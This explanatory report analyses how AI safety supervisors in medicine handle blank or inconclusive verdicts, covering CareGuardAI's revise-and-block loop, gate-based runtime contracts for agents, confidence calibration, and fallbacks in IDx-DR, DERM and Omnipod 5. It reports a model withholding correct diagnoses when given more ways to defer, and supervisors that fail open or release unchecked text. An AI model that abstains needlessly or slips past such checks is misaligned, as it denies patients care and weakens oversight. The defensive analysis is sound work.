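Software doesn't always detect when a model has failed. *CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) describes a research system that suggests diagnoses for patients with rare diseases, using Google's Gemma 4 model on a local machine. One component ranks the candidate diagnoses and another, the verifier, confirms, flags or refutes the top one. Early in development, the model silently returned empty responses because the software had not turned off its "thinking" feature, which put the reasoning in a separate field and left the response field blank. Chen now turns the feature off in every call and uses fixed rules or templates when a response is empty or malformed.

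In a clinical product, the release step should require an explicit "allow" for each particular proposal, so that a blank verdict counts as missing and starts the fallback. If the step instead looks for the word "block" and releases everything else, a blank verdict counts as permission.

CausalOdyssey's verifier only adjusts a confidence score and does not block output. In Chen's evaluation, 14 of 1,122 patients had no valid verdict. In such cases, the software bases the adjustment on fixed checks of the patient's findings, which are probably a weaker substitute. The top diagnosis was correct for 51.4% of the patients where the model confirmed it and 12.1% where the model refuted it. When Chen applied a fixed rule to the same evidence, the figures were 52.7% and 27.5%, so the rule's refutations were much less reliable. Clinicians should be told when a score they see is based on the substitute.

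The component that writes CausalOdyssey's summaries used its fallback far more often. A strict citation check rejected the model's text for 75.1% of patients, who got a fixed template instead. If a clinical product behaved like this, a manufacturer that tested only the model's summaries would not have tested the text that about three quarters of patients received.

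## Two designs for handling an inconclusive safety check

When a supervisor's verdict is inconclusive, the software can change the output, look for the missing information or pass the case to a person. CareGuardAI, a research system from April 2026 that answers patients' medical questions, rewrites a draft until it passes or it runs out of attempts. Runtime Assurance Contracts, a September 2026 design for AI agents in high-risk work, sets several conditions and treats an unknown result on any of them as a failure.

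### How CareGuardAI revises a draft

Nasarian, Neog and colleagues (2026), in *CareGuardAI*, divide the work among three language models:

1. A small model, the controller, sorts the question into one of six risk categories and looks for signs that the patient is vulnerable, such as pregnancy. If important details are missing, it asks multiple-choice questions. The software then sets instructions for the reply, such as not to name a drug.
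2. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini drafts a reply under those instructions.
3. Two evaluators, both running a small Llama model, score the draft from 1 to 5. One scores the clinical risk and the other the risk of hallucination, meaning invented or illogical claims.
4. If both scores are 2 or less, the software releases the draft. Otherwise GPT-4o-mini rewrites it using the evaluators' feedback, for up to three rounds.

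In one example, a parent asks what to give a child with a fever of 101. The draft gives doses of two drugs and scores 4 on both scales. The rewritten reply recommends asking a healthcare professional and scores 2 and 1, so the parent receives it.

The scale has no "inconclusive" option. If the software cannot read an evaluator's answer, it scores the draft by keywords, which can turn a missing verdict into an "allow". For example, advice to lie down and rest, given to a patient with chest pain, might contain none of the keywords. Nasarian and colleagues do not report how often the software scored drafts this way.

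### Could a patient see a draft that never passed?

If a programmer followed the printed algorithm literally, the system could return an unscored reply. The evaluators score the original draft, the first rewrite and the second. If the second rewrite fails, GPT-4o-mini produces a third and the loop ends. The algorithm then returns this third rewrite unscored and also routes the case to "fallback or escalation". A patient could be reading the reply while the alert about it waits in a queue.

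Nasarian and colleagues evidently did not intend this. In their description of the loop, the system blocks a reply that is still unsafe after all attempts and sends a refusal, such as advice to consult a professional. *Beyond Agreeable Chatbots*, a conference abstract about the same system, also describes revising or blocking replies over the thresholds before release.

The results do not show which version ran. On one set of 466 questions, the system blocked six replies (1.3%), yet only 0.2% of questions, or about one, needed a rewrite. If the system blocked replies only after three rounds, all six would have needed rewrites. It may instead have blocked the worst drafts immediately. Nasarian and colleagues also mention blocking when either score is 5, but this rule is missing from the printed algorithm. They promise to publish the code, which should show which version ran.

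The message that replaces a blocked draft also needs checking. When a patient asks whether apple cider vinegar cures diabetes, the system blocks the draft and replies that no scientific evidence supports this. The reply is sensible, but it is specific to the question, and Nasarian and colleagues give no scores for it. If a model wrote it, the system has released another unchecked output. A clinical product could avoid both problems by discarding the last rewrite, sending a fixed, clinician-approved message and passing the question to a person.

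### What CareGuardAI's results measure

Nasarian and colleagues compared CareGuardAI with GPT-4o-mini alone on three sets of test questions. The table gives the share of replies that scored 2 or less on both scales.

| Test set | Questions | GPT-4o-mini alone | CareGuardAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatientSafeBench (risky patient questions) | 466 | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| MedSafetyBench (harmful medical requests) | 450 | 86.7% | 99.8% |
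| MedHallu (questions with true and false answers) | 200 | 60.0% | 99.5% |

These scores come from the same evaluators that decide whether to release a reply, so if an evaluator misses a kind of error, the system releases the reply and then counts it as safe. The 99.5% therefore does not mean that 99.5% of the replies were true. In a separate test on MedHallu, the hallucination evaluator had an AUROC of 77%. This means roughly that, given a true answer and a false one, it would rate the false one as riskier 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

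The controller's instructions probably account for most of the improvement. On PatientSafeBench, they cut unsafe replies from 19.7% to 2.8% before any evaluator checked a draft. No more than 1.1% of questions in any set needed a rewrite, and the system blocked only eight of 1,116 replies, so the tests provide very little evidence about how the loop ends.

Some replies also pass because they give the patient little to act on. A patient who asks about vitamin D supplements is told that the answer depends on individual factors and that a healthcare provider can help. Nasarian and colleagues count such a reply as a success, although the patient still has to ask someone else. They acknowledge that the system may send low-risk questions to clinicians unnecessarily.

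### Separate conditions instead of one score

CareGuardAI requires both of its scores to pass, so a good hallucination score cannot make up for a bad safety score. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, extends this principle to any number of conditions, which he calls gates. Each gate *g* returns 1 (passed), 0 (failed) or unknown. The agent may act only if acting is the next step in its plan and

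*g*₁ = *g*₂ = … = *g*ₙ = 1.

An unknown result blocks the action just as a failure does. The usual alternative is to multiply each risk signal *m* by a weight *w*, add up the results and act if the total is below a threshold *τ*:

*w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*m*ₙ < *τ*.

A weighted total can stay below the threshold even when one signal is strongly suspicious. Zabolotnii found an example in a software vendor's documentation, where a filter quarantines a message if its weighted total reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be a request for someone's login details scores 0.38 if nothing else about it looks suspicious, so it gets through.

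The same thing could happen with a diuretic dose. Suppose the heart-failure assistant's supervisor scores each dose change on five conditions from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, and releases the change if the average score is at least 0.75.

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| The new dose is within the usual range | 0.98 |
| The weight readings are consistent | 0.97 |
| The patient takes no drug that interacts with it | 0.95 |
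| Her blood pressure is high enough | 0.96 |
| Her kidney results are recent | 0.10 |
| **Average** | **0.79** |

The average score passes, so the patient doubles her dose based on an eight-month-old kidney test. If each condition had to score at least 0.9, the software would withhold the dose and record which condition failed, so the clinic would know to order a blood test.

Zabolotnii also specifies what an agent can do after a failure. In his example, an agent preparing a medication order has an out-of-date medication list, so it refreshes the list and tries again. A qualified clinician must then approve the order by a deadline. If no clinician is available by then, the agent holds the order or stops, and never approves it automatically. An approval lapses if the patient's data, the rules or the order itself changes before the agent acts. Each action has a limited number of retries, after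 which the agent can only escalate, hold or stop. This limit would have prevented the ambiguity at the end of CareGuardAI's loop.

### What Zabolotnii tested

Zabolotnii tested the rule on AI coding agents and included no clinical cases. He built 87 faulty changes to software files and 87 acceptable ones. Of the faulty changes, 63 should have been blocked and 24 needed human review. With the vendor's weights and threshold, the total-score rule let through 56 of the 63 and all 24 that needed review. The separate gates at first let through seven that needed review. After Zabolotnii improved the detectors, that number fell to zero, but he retested them on the same cases that had exposed the gaps.

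The total-score rule did as well as the other rule once Zabolotnii had tuned it in hindsight. He proves that, with yes-or-no signals that can each occur alone, the two rules always agree if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Any single warning is then enough to refuse, and nothing can offset it. A manufacturer could therefore use a total safely in this simple case, but a later change to one weight could make it unsafe without anyone noticing.

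Neither rule can catch a fault that no detector looks for. An OpenAI coding model wrote 124 further cases without seeing the detectors, and both rules let through the same 35 of 79 faulty changes. Zabolotnii judged that the detectors should have covered 62 of the 79, and 16 of those 62 (26%) got through. Whichever rule it uses, a supervisor that does not check potassium may pass a diuretic dose that is dangerous for a patient with low potassium.

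Zabolotnii also ran 72 simulated attempts to merge code. In all 72, both the full design and an ordinary program written to the same policy made the decision that two AI judges expected. None of the attempts required the fallback, which is to hold an action when no reviewer is available. He tested that fallback only in short scenarios that he wrote himself.

He does not claim that the design proves a system safe, and he warns that refusals can do harm by delaying care, denying service or making patients compete for scarce reviewers. Each added gate also gives a proposal another way to be refused. If each of six gates passed 98% of proposals, independently of the others, about 11% of proposals would fail at least one. At that rate, the heart-failure assistant would withhold about 20 of its 180 daily dose changes.

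### How wide to make the inconclusive band

Suppose the assistant's supervisor estimates the chance that each proposed dose change would do harm. It allows changes that score below a lower limit and blocks those that score above an upper one. Changes that score between the limits, in the inconclusive band, go to the fallback. Some authorised diagnostic devices can also return an inconclusive result.

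Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define two measures for a system that can answer "don't know". *Coverage* is the share of all cases that it answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. For a supervisor over dose changes, an answered case is a released proposal. If the software releases *C* sound proposals and *E* harmful ones out of *N*, then

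coverage = (*C* + *E*) / *N*, and selective risk = *E* / (*C* + *E*).

In an invented example, the supervisor scores 1,000 dose changes, 40 of them harmful.

| Estimated chance of harm | Proposals | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 800 | 4 |
| 2% to 10% | 120 | 6 |
| 10% to 50% | 50 | 12 |
| Over 50% (blocked) | 30 | 18 |

Widening the band has this effect:

| Inconclusive band | Released | Harmful among them | Coverage | Selective risk | Sent to fallback |
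|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 970 | 22 | 97% | 2.3% | 0 |
| 10% to 50% | 920 | 10 | 92% | 1.1% | 50 |
| 2% to 50% | 800 | 4 | 80% | 0.5% | 170 |

The narrower band holds back about three sound proposals for each harmful one. Widening it to start at 2% stops six more harmful proposals but holds back another 114 sound ones, or 19 for each additional harmful one. At the assistant's volume, the wider band would send about 31 dose changes a day to the fallback instead of nine, and the clinic would need staff to handle them. Selective risk also doesn't account for what happens to proposals after they are held back, such as a tired nurse releasing the harmful ones by approving everything in the queue.

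Emergency warnings fail open, so the system sends them when the verdict is inconclusive. Raising the upper limit of the band would therefore mean more warnings, including more false alarms.

Withholding uncertain answers often reduces errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv's image classifier mislabelled about 6.5% of pictures when it had to label them all, but only 0.9% when it labelled just the 79% it was most confident about. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that withholding low-confidence answers to scientific and biomedical questions often halved the error rate.

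But giving a model more ways to withhold an answer does not guarantee this. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave a Qwen model 200 synthetic cases, made by revealing a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the findings for each of 50 patients. When the model could only diagnose or abstain, it gave 105 right diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. When it could also ask for one more finding or defer to a clinician, it gave 78 right and 30 wrong, so it had mostly withheld diagnoses that it would have got right. Coverage (the share of cases it diagnosed) fell from 68.5% to 54.0%, while selective risk (the share of its diagnoses that were wrong) rose from 23% to 28%.

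It also requested more information in half of the cases that already included every finding. A fallback that orders another blood test when the safety check is inconclusive therefore needs a limit on repeat tests.

### Calibrating the supervisor's confidence

A language model can output a confidence score with each verdict, and a manufacturer might treat any verdict scored below 90% as inconclusive. This assumes that the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the verdicts scored at 90% are right.

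A model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 medical exam questions. GPT-4o-mini, the model that writes CareGuardAI's drafts, stated an average confidence of 90% but got only 71% right. About 25% of its answers were wrong despite a stated confidence above 80%. A check that treated answers at or below 80% confidence as inconclusive would have caught only about one in six of the model's errors.

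GPT-5 did much better, answering 83% of questions correctly with an average confidence of 81%. Tahermazandarani and colleagues then replaced each correct answer with the option "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time, and its average confidence was still 69%. So a model may be well calibrated on ordinary questions but overconfident when information is missing, which is when a supervisor most needs to return "inconclusive".

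*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a similar problem in a newer model, GPT-6 Luna. In a pilot with legal questions, the model chose an answer for 60% of the questions that had no correct option, with an average confidence of 91% in those choices. Rejecting answers below 90% confidence removed many of the errors, but the researchers note that finding such a threshold requires labelled data.

To set the confidence threshold for a clinical supervisor, the manufacturer needs cases in which clinicians have judged whether each proposal was safe. It sorts these cases by the supervisor's confidence and looks for the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate among released proposals below a target, with a margin for chance. This is Geifman and El-Yaniv's method. The stated confidence does not have to be a true probability, but the method releases more cases if confidence is higher for right answers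 than for wrong ones. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies a similar method to language models that judge other models' answers. If the judge is uncertain, it searches the web for more evidence, and if it is still uncertain, it flags the case for a person.

Calibration cannot make a poor supervisor better at telling safe proposals from harmful ones. *MedBayes-Lite* (2025) describes a layer that greatly reduced the calibration error of models answering medical exam questions but did not improve their overall trade-off between coverage and selective risk. CareGuardAI's scores would be hard to use for a band. Its average clinical-risk score on PatientSafeBench was 2.02, so nearly every released reply must have scored exactly 2, and lowering the threshold to 1 would withhold almost all of them.

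A threshold chosen from labelled cases is also reliable only for similar cases. If a manufacturer set it using heart-failure patients with healthy kidneys, the error rate could be much higher among patients with kidney disease. The manufacturer would need labelled cases from those patients too, and would have to recheck the threshold whenever it changed the supervisor's underlying model.

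## Autonomous retinal and skin diagnosis without a clinician checking each result

The makers of two authorised diagnostic devices have already had to decide what happens when their software cannot give an answer. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, sorts suspicious moles and other skin lesions in the UK's National Health Service (NHS). Both makers make a reliance claim, which means staff may act on certain results before a clinician has checked them. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* urges more manufacturers to claim that clinicians can "rely" on an output instead of having to "review" it, and accepts that this takes more evidence.

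### How IDx-DR handles a poor photograph

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 for adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. Staff at a primary care practice photograph each retina twice, and software on a remote server analyses the four images.

One algorithm checks the photographs' focus, colour balance and exposure, and whether they show the right part of the retina. A second algorithm looks for disease only if the photographs pass. The practice then gets one of two results, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or rescreen in 12 months. Unlike a safety supervisor, the quality check screens the input.

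If the photographs fail, the software tells the operator whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, set out what the operator did next:

1. Retake the photographs, up to three attempts in all.
2. If they still fail, put in drops to widen the pupils, and wait until the pupils reach 5 mm or 30 minutes have passed.
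3. Make up to three more attempts.
4. If those fail too, record "insufficient quality" as the final result.

About 65% of participants needed only one set of photographs, and another 12% needed only a retake without drops. The remaining 24% needed the drops, and most of them (20% of all participants) then needed only one more set. Changing the conditions by using drops helped more people than repeating the test without them. For the heart-failure assistant's out-of-date kidney result, the equivalent of the drops is a new blood test.

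According to the label, as described in FDA's decision summary (reposted in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*), staff should immediately retest or refer any patient who still has no result. A patient with no result even after the drops should see an eye specialist, because the cause may be a cataract or sight-threatening retinopathy.

### The pivotal trial

IDx, the manufacturer, funded a trial that enrolled 900 people at ten US primary care practices between January and July 2017. Partway through, the practices began seeking out people with high blood sugar, so that enough participants would have retinopathy. The operators had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training. A contractor locked the software and kept the results from IDx until the trial ended.

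After IDx-DR gave its final result, a certified photographer took wider, stereoscopic pictures and a scan of each participant's retina. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the pictures without seeing IDx-DR's result. The trial judged the software against their grading, which served as the reference standard.

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Abràmoff and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The raw counts give 87.4% and 89.5%. Both sets of figures exceed the trial's targets of 85% and 82.5%, but the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be below the target. The statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%.

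Of the 892 people who completed the trial, 40 had no reference grading. IDx-DR gave a disease result for 819 of the other 852, a coverage of 96.1%. The counts for all 852 are as follows.

| IDx-DR's result | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Insufficient quality | 10 | 23 | 33 |
| **Total** | **208** | **644** | **852** |

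### Counting the patients without a result

The published sensitivity and specificity leave out the 33 people with unusable photographs. How to count them depends on what the practice does with them. If it follows the label and refers them all, the ten with disease count as caught and the 23 without it as false alarms. If it sends them all home, the ten count as missed and the 23 as correctly cleared.

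| What happens to the 33 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the analysis | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
| All referred | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |
| All sent home | 173/208 = 83.2% | 579/644 = 89.9% |

The same software therefore has a sensitivity of 88.0% or 83.2%, depending on what staff do after an "insufficient quality" result. The lower figure is below the 85% target. IDx can defend the higher figure only if practices refer these patients and the patients go. The trial did not test this, and Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended.

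Abràmoff and colleagues publish a worst-case sensitivity of 80.7%, which assumes that IDx-DR was wrong about all 40 people without a reference grading. This figure still leaves out the unusable photographs.

FDA's summary gives the number of unusable results as 33 in one place and 38 in another. Using 38 leaves the sensitivities in the table unchanged but lowers the specificity to 85.7% when everyone with an unusable result is referred. The summary also describes the 33 as people who had an "insufficient quality" result or no output. No output could mean that the server or internet connection had failed, so the combined figure does not show how often the service was down.

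The people who go without a result may also differ from the rest. Of the 33 people without a result, 30% had the disease, compared with 24% of those who got one, though with so few people this could be chance. Abràmoff and colleagues compare all 73 people excluded from the analysis, including the 40 without a reference grading, with the 819 included. Of the 73, 48% had a clouded lens or one that the graders could not assess, compared with 10% of the 819. Black participants made up 47% of the 73 and 28% of the 819. They report no significant difference by race, although a gap this wide would rarely arise by chance in groups of this size. If a fallback means a second appointment and a longer wait, a manufacturer should report how many people get it and who they are.

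An accuracy study can address most of this by reporting the full table, with a row for "no result", and calculating sensitivity and specificity for the fallback stated on the label. FDA's rules for this type of device similarly require performance data "across the range of available device outcomes" and a label that summarises performance for each output.

### What Skin Analytics claims for DERM

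DERM assesses patients whose GP has referred them urgently for suspected skin cancer. A trained member of staff photographs the lesion with a smartphone through a dermoscope, a magnifying lens for skin. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway without a clinician looking at the image, and receives the result with advice on when to seek help again. If DERM labels it cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case.

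The reliance claim therefore covers only the benign results. If a lesion has features of several types, DERM reports the most serious type, so patients with such lesions tend to go to a dermatologist.

DERM is not suitable for lesions under hair or nails, on mucous membranes, or on the palms and soles. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) puts the ineligible share at about 25% of lesions on the urgent pathway. (NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises the NHS on which technologies to use.) These patients need another route, usually a dermatologist who looks at the photographs or sees them in person. DERM's coverage is therefore at most about 75%. This is not directly comparable with IDx-DR's 96%, which excludes people with blurred vision or earlier eye treatment because the trial did not enrol them.

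### The conditions on autonomous use

DERM has a class III CE mark, a European certification for medical devices in the highest risk class. NICE's committee first proposed more research, but in May 2025 it recommended DERM for three years while Skin Analytics collects further evidence. A clinician must review the results of people with black or brown skin, and the NHS must monitor DERM's accuracy. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

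The extra review for darker skin reflects a gap in the data. One of the two main comparative studies included no people with black skin, and in the other they made up 1%. Skin Analytics has since reported no missed cancers in people with black or brown skin, but NICE considered the numbers too small. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* explains that the company's platform applies the condition by automatically sending these patients to a clinician when DERM would have discharged them. This affects 2–4% of patients. The review is a fallback for missing evidence, and it happens even when the software returns a confident answer.

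NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* adds that patients should give informed consent, and that a hospital new to DERM should consider having a clinician check each result until it is confident in its own procedures. The British Association of Dermatologists goes further, recommending in The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS* that a dermatologist have some input for every patient until there is more evidence.

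### How well the evidence supports discharge

NICE relied partly on two studies that compared DERM with dermatologists.

| Study | Measure | DERM | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-005 (dermatologists used images) | Sensitivity | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| | Specificity | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| DERM-003 (dermatologists saw patients) | Sensitivity | 96.0% | 93.8% |
| | Specificity | 45.0% | 77.4% |

Neither study was designed to show that DERM is as good as a dermatologist, and the small differences in sensitivity could be due to chance. The low specificity in DERM-003 means DERM flagged more than half of the harmless lesions. These false alarms take up dermatologists' time but do not put those patients at risk of a missed cancer.

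Skin Analytics also gave NICE data from routine NHS use, which showed 97% sensitivity for cancer. The data covered 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 had been assessed by a recent version of DERM and had a final diagnosis that NICE could use. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Anderson, Lo and Guitera, 2024) notes that the company had changed the algorithm partway through the period covered by an earlier set of real-world data. IDx-DR's trial, by contrast, tested one locked version.

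Much of DERM's early use also included a second reader, a clinician who checked its benign results. At two NHS trusts, second readers overturned 40–50% of the discharges that DERM proposed. Results from use with a second reader measure DERM and the reader together, so they cannot show what happens without the reader. NICE's assessors estimated that a second reader could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, so removing the reader would mean missing about three more cancers in every 100. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) therefore asks for separate data on autonomous and reviewed use. It suggests, but does not require, that hospitals count test failures and indeterminate findings while they still have a second reader.

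In its October announcement, Skin Analytics (2026) claims that DERM correctly rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time. McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, in *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, report the same percentage as a *negative predictive value*, the share of benign results that are right. This value depends heavily on how rare cancer is. NICE puts cancer at 6% of urgent referrals, so software that called every lesion benign would score 94%. Among 1,000 lesions, 60 of them cancers, a device with 95% sensitivity and 73% specificity would clear about 686 harmless lesions and three cancers. Its negative predictive value would be 99.6%, even though it missed one cancer in 20.

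NHS England counted over 650,000 urgent referrals in 2023/24 and expects DERM to discharge around 30% of cases. If DERM did this nationally and 99.5% of the discharges were correct, about 975 of the 195,000 patients discharged each year would have cancer. Dermatologists also miss cancers, so not all of these would be extra misses. But the only protection these patients have left is the advice to come back if the lesion changes, so that advice should be tested as part of the product.

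### The results from 2026

*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* covers DERM's first three months at a hospital in North West England. DERM's sensitivity was 95.3%, compared with 88.5% for the dermatologists. Of the lesions it flagged, 46.5% were cancer, compared with 62.1% of those the dermatologists flagged.

Evidence on fully autonomous discharge is newer. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports a conference study of 8,391 patients at two hospitals, led by Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London. HealthDay does not name the software but describes it as class III, and Skin Analytics says DERM is the only AI with that certification for autonomous use. The AI would have discharged 37% of patients at one hospital and 32% at the other. After exclusions, the hospitals discharged 31% and 25%, so a hospital that planned its staffing around the first pair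 of figures would have had too few dermatologists.

Missed cancers were rare, and the researchers found no harm to patients "within available follow-up". That qualification matters because discharged patients normally have no biopsy. If nobody checks the benign results, a missed cancer is discovered only when the patient returns or a cancer registry records the diagnosis. Every participant in the IDx-DR trial had a second examination, whatever the software found. A hospital running DERM autonomously would have to arrange a similar check, for instance by having dermatologists review a random sample of discharges.

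Use is growing faster than this evidence. Skin Analytics announced in October 2026 that all 18 NHS trusts in South East England would start using DERM from the autumn. University of Southampton's *REAL-DERM* describes a comparative study in up to 16 trusts that includes an autonomous-use arm, but its results have not yet been published. In June, Skin Analytics (2026) launched DERM Zero, which makes autonomous assessments from smartphone photographs taken without a dermoscope. Its accuracy and rate of unusable images may differ from those measured with a dermoscope.

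IDx-DR's reliance claim matches its evidence more closely than DERM's does. One trial tested the same software that the claim covers, with the same kind of novice operator and in the same kind of practice, and recorded the patients who got no answer. DERM's evidence comes from more patients, but it combines different software versions, involves second readers and has incomplete follow-up, which is a good reason for NICE's conditions.

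### From photographs to free text

A supervisor that checks an AI's messages has a harder task than either device. IDx-DR has three possible results, so a trial can count every combination of result and disease in a table of six cells. A message to a patient can contain any advice in any wording, and experts may disagree about whether it is safe. Messages also have no equivalent of focus or exposure, which software can check in a photograph without knowing the diagnosis. A fluent reply that omits a dangerous drug interaction looks much like a good one.

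An image quality check catches only poor photographs. IDx-DR missed 25 people with retinopathy whose images had passed. It also did not flag six of 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, because IDx had not designed it to look for that disease.

Both devices are also used for conditions that allow some delay. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, as FDA noted when it weighed the risk of missed cases. A referral is therefore an adequate fallback for a patient with no result, though it would not help the patient with chest tightness.

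A manufacturer can make a supervisor more like these devices by narrowing what it checks. A diuretic proposal specifies a drug, a dose and a start date, so clinicians can grade each proposal as safe or harmful, and a trial can count how often the supervisor allowed each kind, blocked it or returned no usable verdict. The heart-failure assistant could have a table of these counts for its dose changes long before anyone could produce one for its conversation.

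## Automated insulin delivery when the controller or sensor drops out

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin and cannot go long without the drug, so an automated insulin system has to keep treating them when one of its parts drops out. FDA's rules for these systems require this, and their manuals specify what each system does minute by minute.

### Why the pump can neither stop nor carry on

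A glucose sensor under the skin sends a reading every five minutes to a dosing algorithm, called the controller, which sets the dose a pump delivers. In Insulet's Omnipod 5, the pump and the algorithm are both in a small Pod that sticks to the skin for up to three days. According to Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025), the algorithm predicts the wearer's glucose 60 minutes ahead, then raises, lowers or pauses basal insulin, the steady background supply. The wearer still has to request a larger dose, called a bolus, at meals.

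If the readings stop, the simplest responses are to stop the insulin or to keep repeating the last dose. Stopping protects against low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia), which can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death. But the Pod holds only rapid-acting insulin, so little remains active a few hours after delivery stops. The wearer's glucose then rises and may lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can also be fatal.

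Repeating the last dose is dangerous because it can deliver too much insulin. In an invented example, a woman needs 0.8 units an hour to hold her glucose steady, and each extra unit lowers it by 50 mg/dL. Her glucose is 250, so the algorithm has tripled her insulin to 2.4 units an hour when the sensor drops out. One hour at that rate would eventually bring her glucose down to 170, two hours to 90, which is normal, and three hours to 10, which would probably kill her.

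### What Omnipod 5 does when readings stop

The algorithm runs on the Pod, so losing the phone or handheld controller does not interrupt automated dosing. If the Pod gets no sensor readings for 20 minutes, it enters a degraded mode that Insulet calls "Automated: Limited". In this mode it compares two hourly rates every five minutes and delivers the lower. One is the basal rate programmed for that time of day, which the Pod would use with automation off. The other is the "adaptive rate", a baseline that the algorithm calculates from the wearer's recent daily insulin use.

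| Time since the last reading | What happens |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | The Pod stays in ordinary automated mode |
| 20 minutes | The Pod switches to the lower of the two rates, and the app displays "Limited"; if the algorithm had already paused insulin, the pause continues for up to 40 more minutes |
| 1 hour | Any such pause ends and insulin resumes at the lower rate; the Pod beeps three times, and the phone sounds and vibrates for three seconds |
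| After 1 hour | The phone repeats its alarm every 15 minutes until the wearer acknowledges it; a new alarm follows every hour until readings return |
| When a valid reading arrives | Full automation resumes |

The last row comes from FDA's summary of the algorithm, which Innolitics reposts. The summary also confirms that the wearer gets no more than her programmed basal insulin in this mode.

The lower rate is a cautious choice, presumably because too much insulin can cause serious harm sooner than slightly too little. Suppose the woman in the example has a programmed rate of 0.8 units an hour and an adaptive rate of 0.6, so she gets 0.05 units every five minutes. If she needs 0.8 units an hour, she will be 1.6 units short after eight hours of sleep in this mode and will wake with her glucose about 80 mg/dL higher than it would have been. That is undesirable, but far less dangerous than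 eight hours without insulin.

The Pod limits a pause to one hour but can continue the basal rate until readings return or the wearer switches to manual mode. This makes sense because a pause is safe only briefly, while people can live on a programmed basal rate. However, the basal rate doesn't respond if the wearer's glucose falls, and it may be too high after a large bolus or hard exercise. The wearer has to check their glucose with a fingerstick meter and treat a low themselves.

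When readings have been missing for between 20 minutes and an hour, the manual describes no alarm, only the word "Limited" on the app. According to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Out of Range Alert on the t:slim X2 Insulin Pump*, another system's algorithm, Control-IQ, also works for up to 20 minutes without the sensor and then reverts to the wearer's programmed settings. But that pump alerts the wearer at 20 minutes by default, a time she can change. An earlier alert gives her longer to fix the connection but wakes her more often for gaps that would have ended by themselves.

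Omnipod 5 also uses its limited mode while a new sensor warms up, so wearers encounter the fallback in ordinary use. A fault in it would probably show up sooner than a fault in a fallback that ran only during rare outages.

### When the readings arrive but look wrong

A broken sensor may keep sending readings, much as a broken supervisor may keep returning "allow". The Omnipod 5 algorithm partly guards against this by checking whether glucose responds to its dosing. If it has paused insulin for too long with little effect on a low reading, or delivered its maximum for too long with little effect on a high one, it treats this as a sign of a problem. The sensor may be wrong, or insulin may be leaking from under the Pod.

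The system then sounds a "Check blood glucose" alarm and enters the limited mode. Insulet tells the wearer to measure her glucose with a meter before she taps "OK" to return to full automation. On older Pods, she has to switch to manual mode for at least five minutes.

How automation resumes therefore depends on why it stopped. One valid reading is enough after a lost connection, but after suspicious readings a person has to confirm that it is safe to resume. That confirmation relies on the person's honesty, since they can tap "OK" without taking a measurement.

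A clinical AI supervisor could use the same distinction. A hospital might let it resume automatically after a brief network fault, but require a person's approval if it had allowed every dose change for two days when it usually blocks 3% of them.

### What FDA requires

FDA regulates the pump and the dosing algorithm as separate devices, so that one company's algorithm can work with another's pump. It places both in class II, the middle of its three risk classes, and sets "special controls", or requirements specific to that type of device, for each. *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (FDA, 2022) covers the pump (21 CFR 880.5730), and *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (FDA, 2022) covers the algorithm (21 CFR 862.1356). FDA cleared a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm under the algorithm rule in a letter dated 3 December 2025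 (FDA, 2025).

Both rules require the manufacturer to keep therapy safe when communication is "interrupted, lost, or re-established after an interruption", but they differ in some details.

| | Pump | Dosing algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a safe response | "reverting to a pre-programmed, safe drug delivery rate" | None |
| What validation must show about critical events during a loss of communication | The pump handles them appropriately during and after the interruption | The algorithm handles and logs them appropriately during and after the interruption |
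| Data outside the specified limits | The pump keeps operating safely | The algorithm keeps operating safely |
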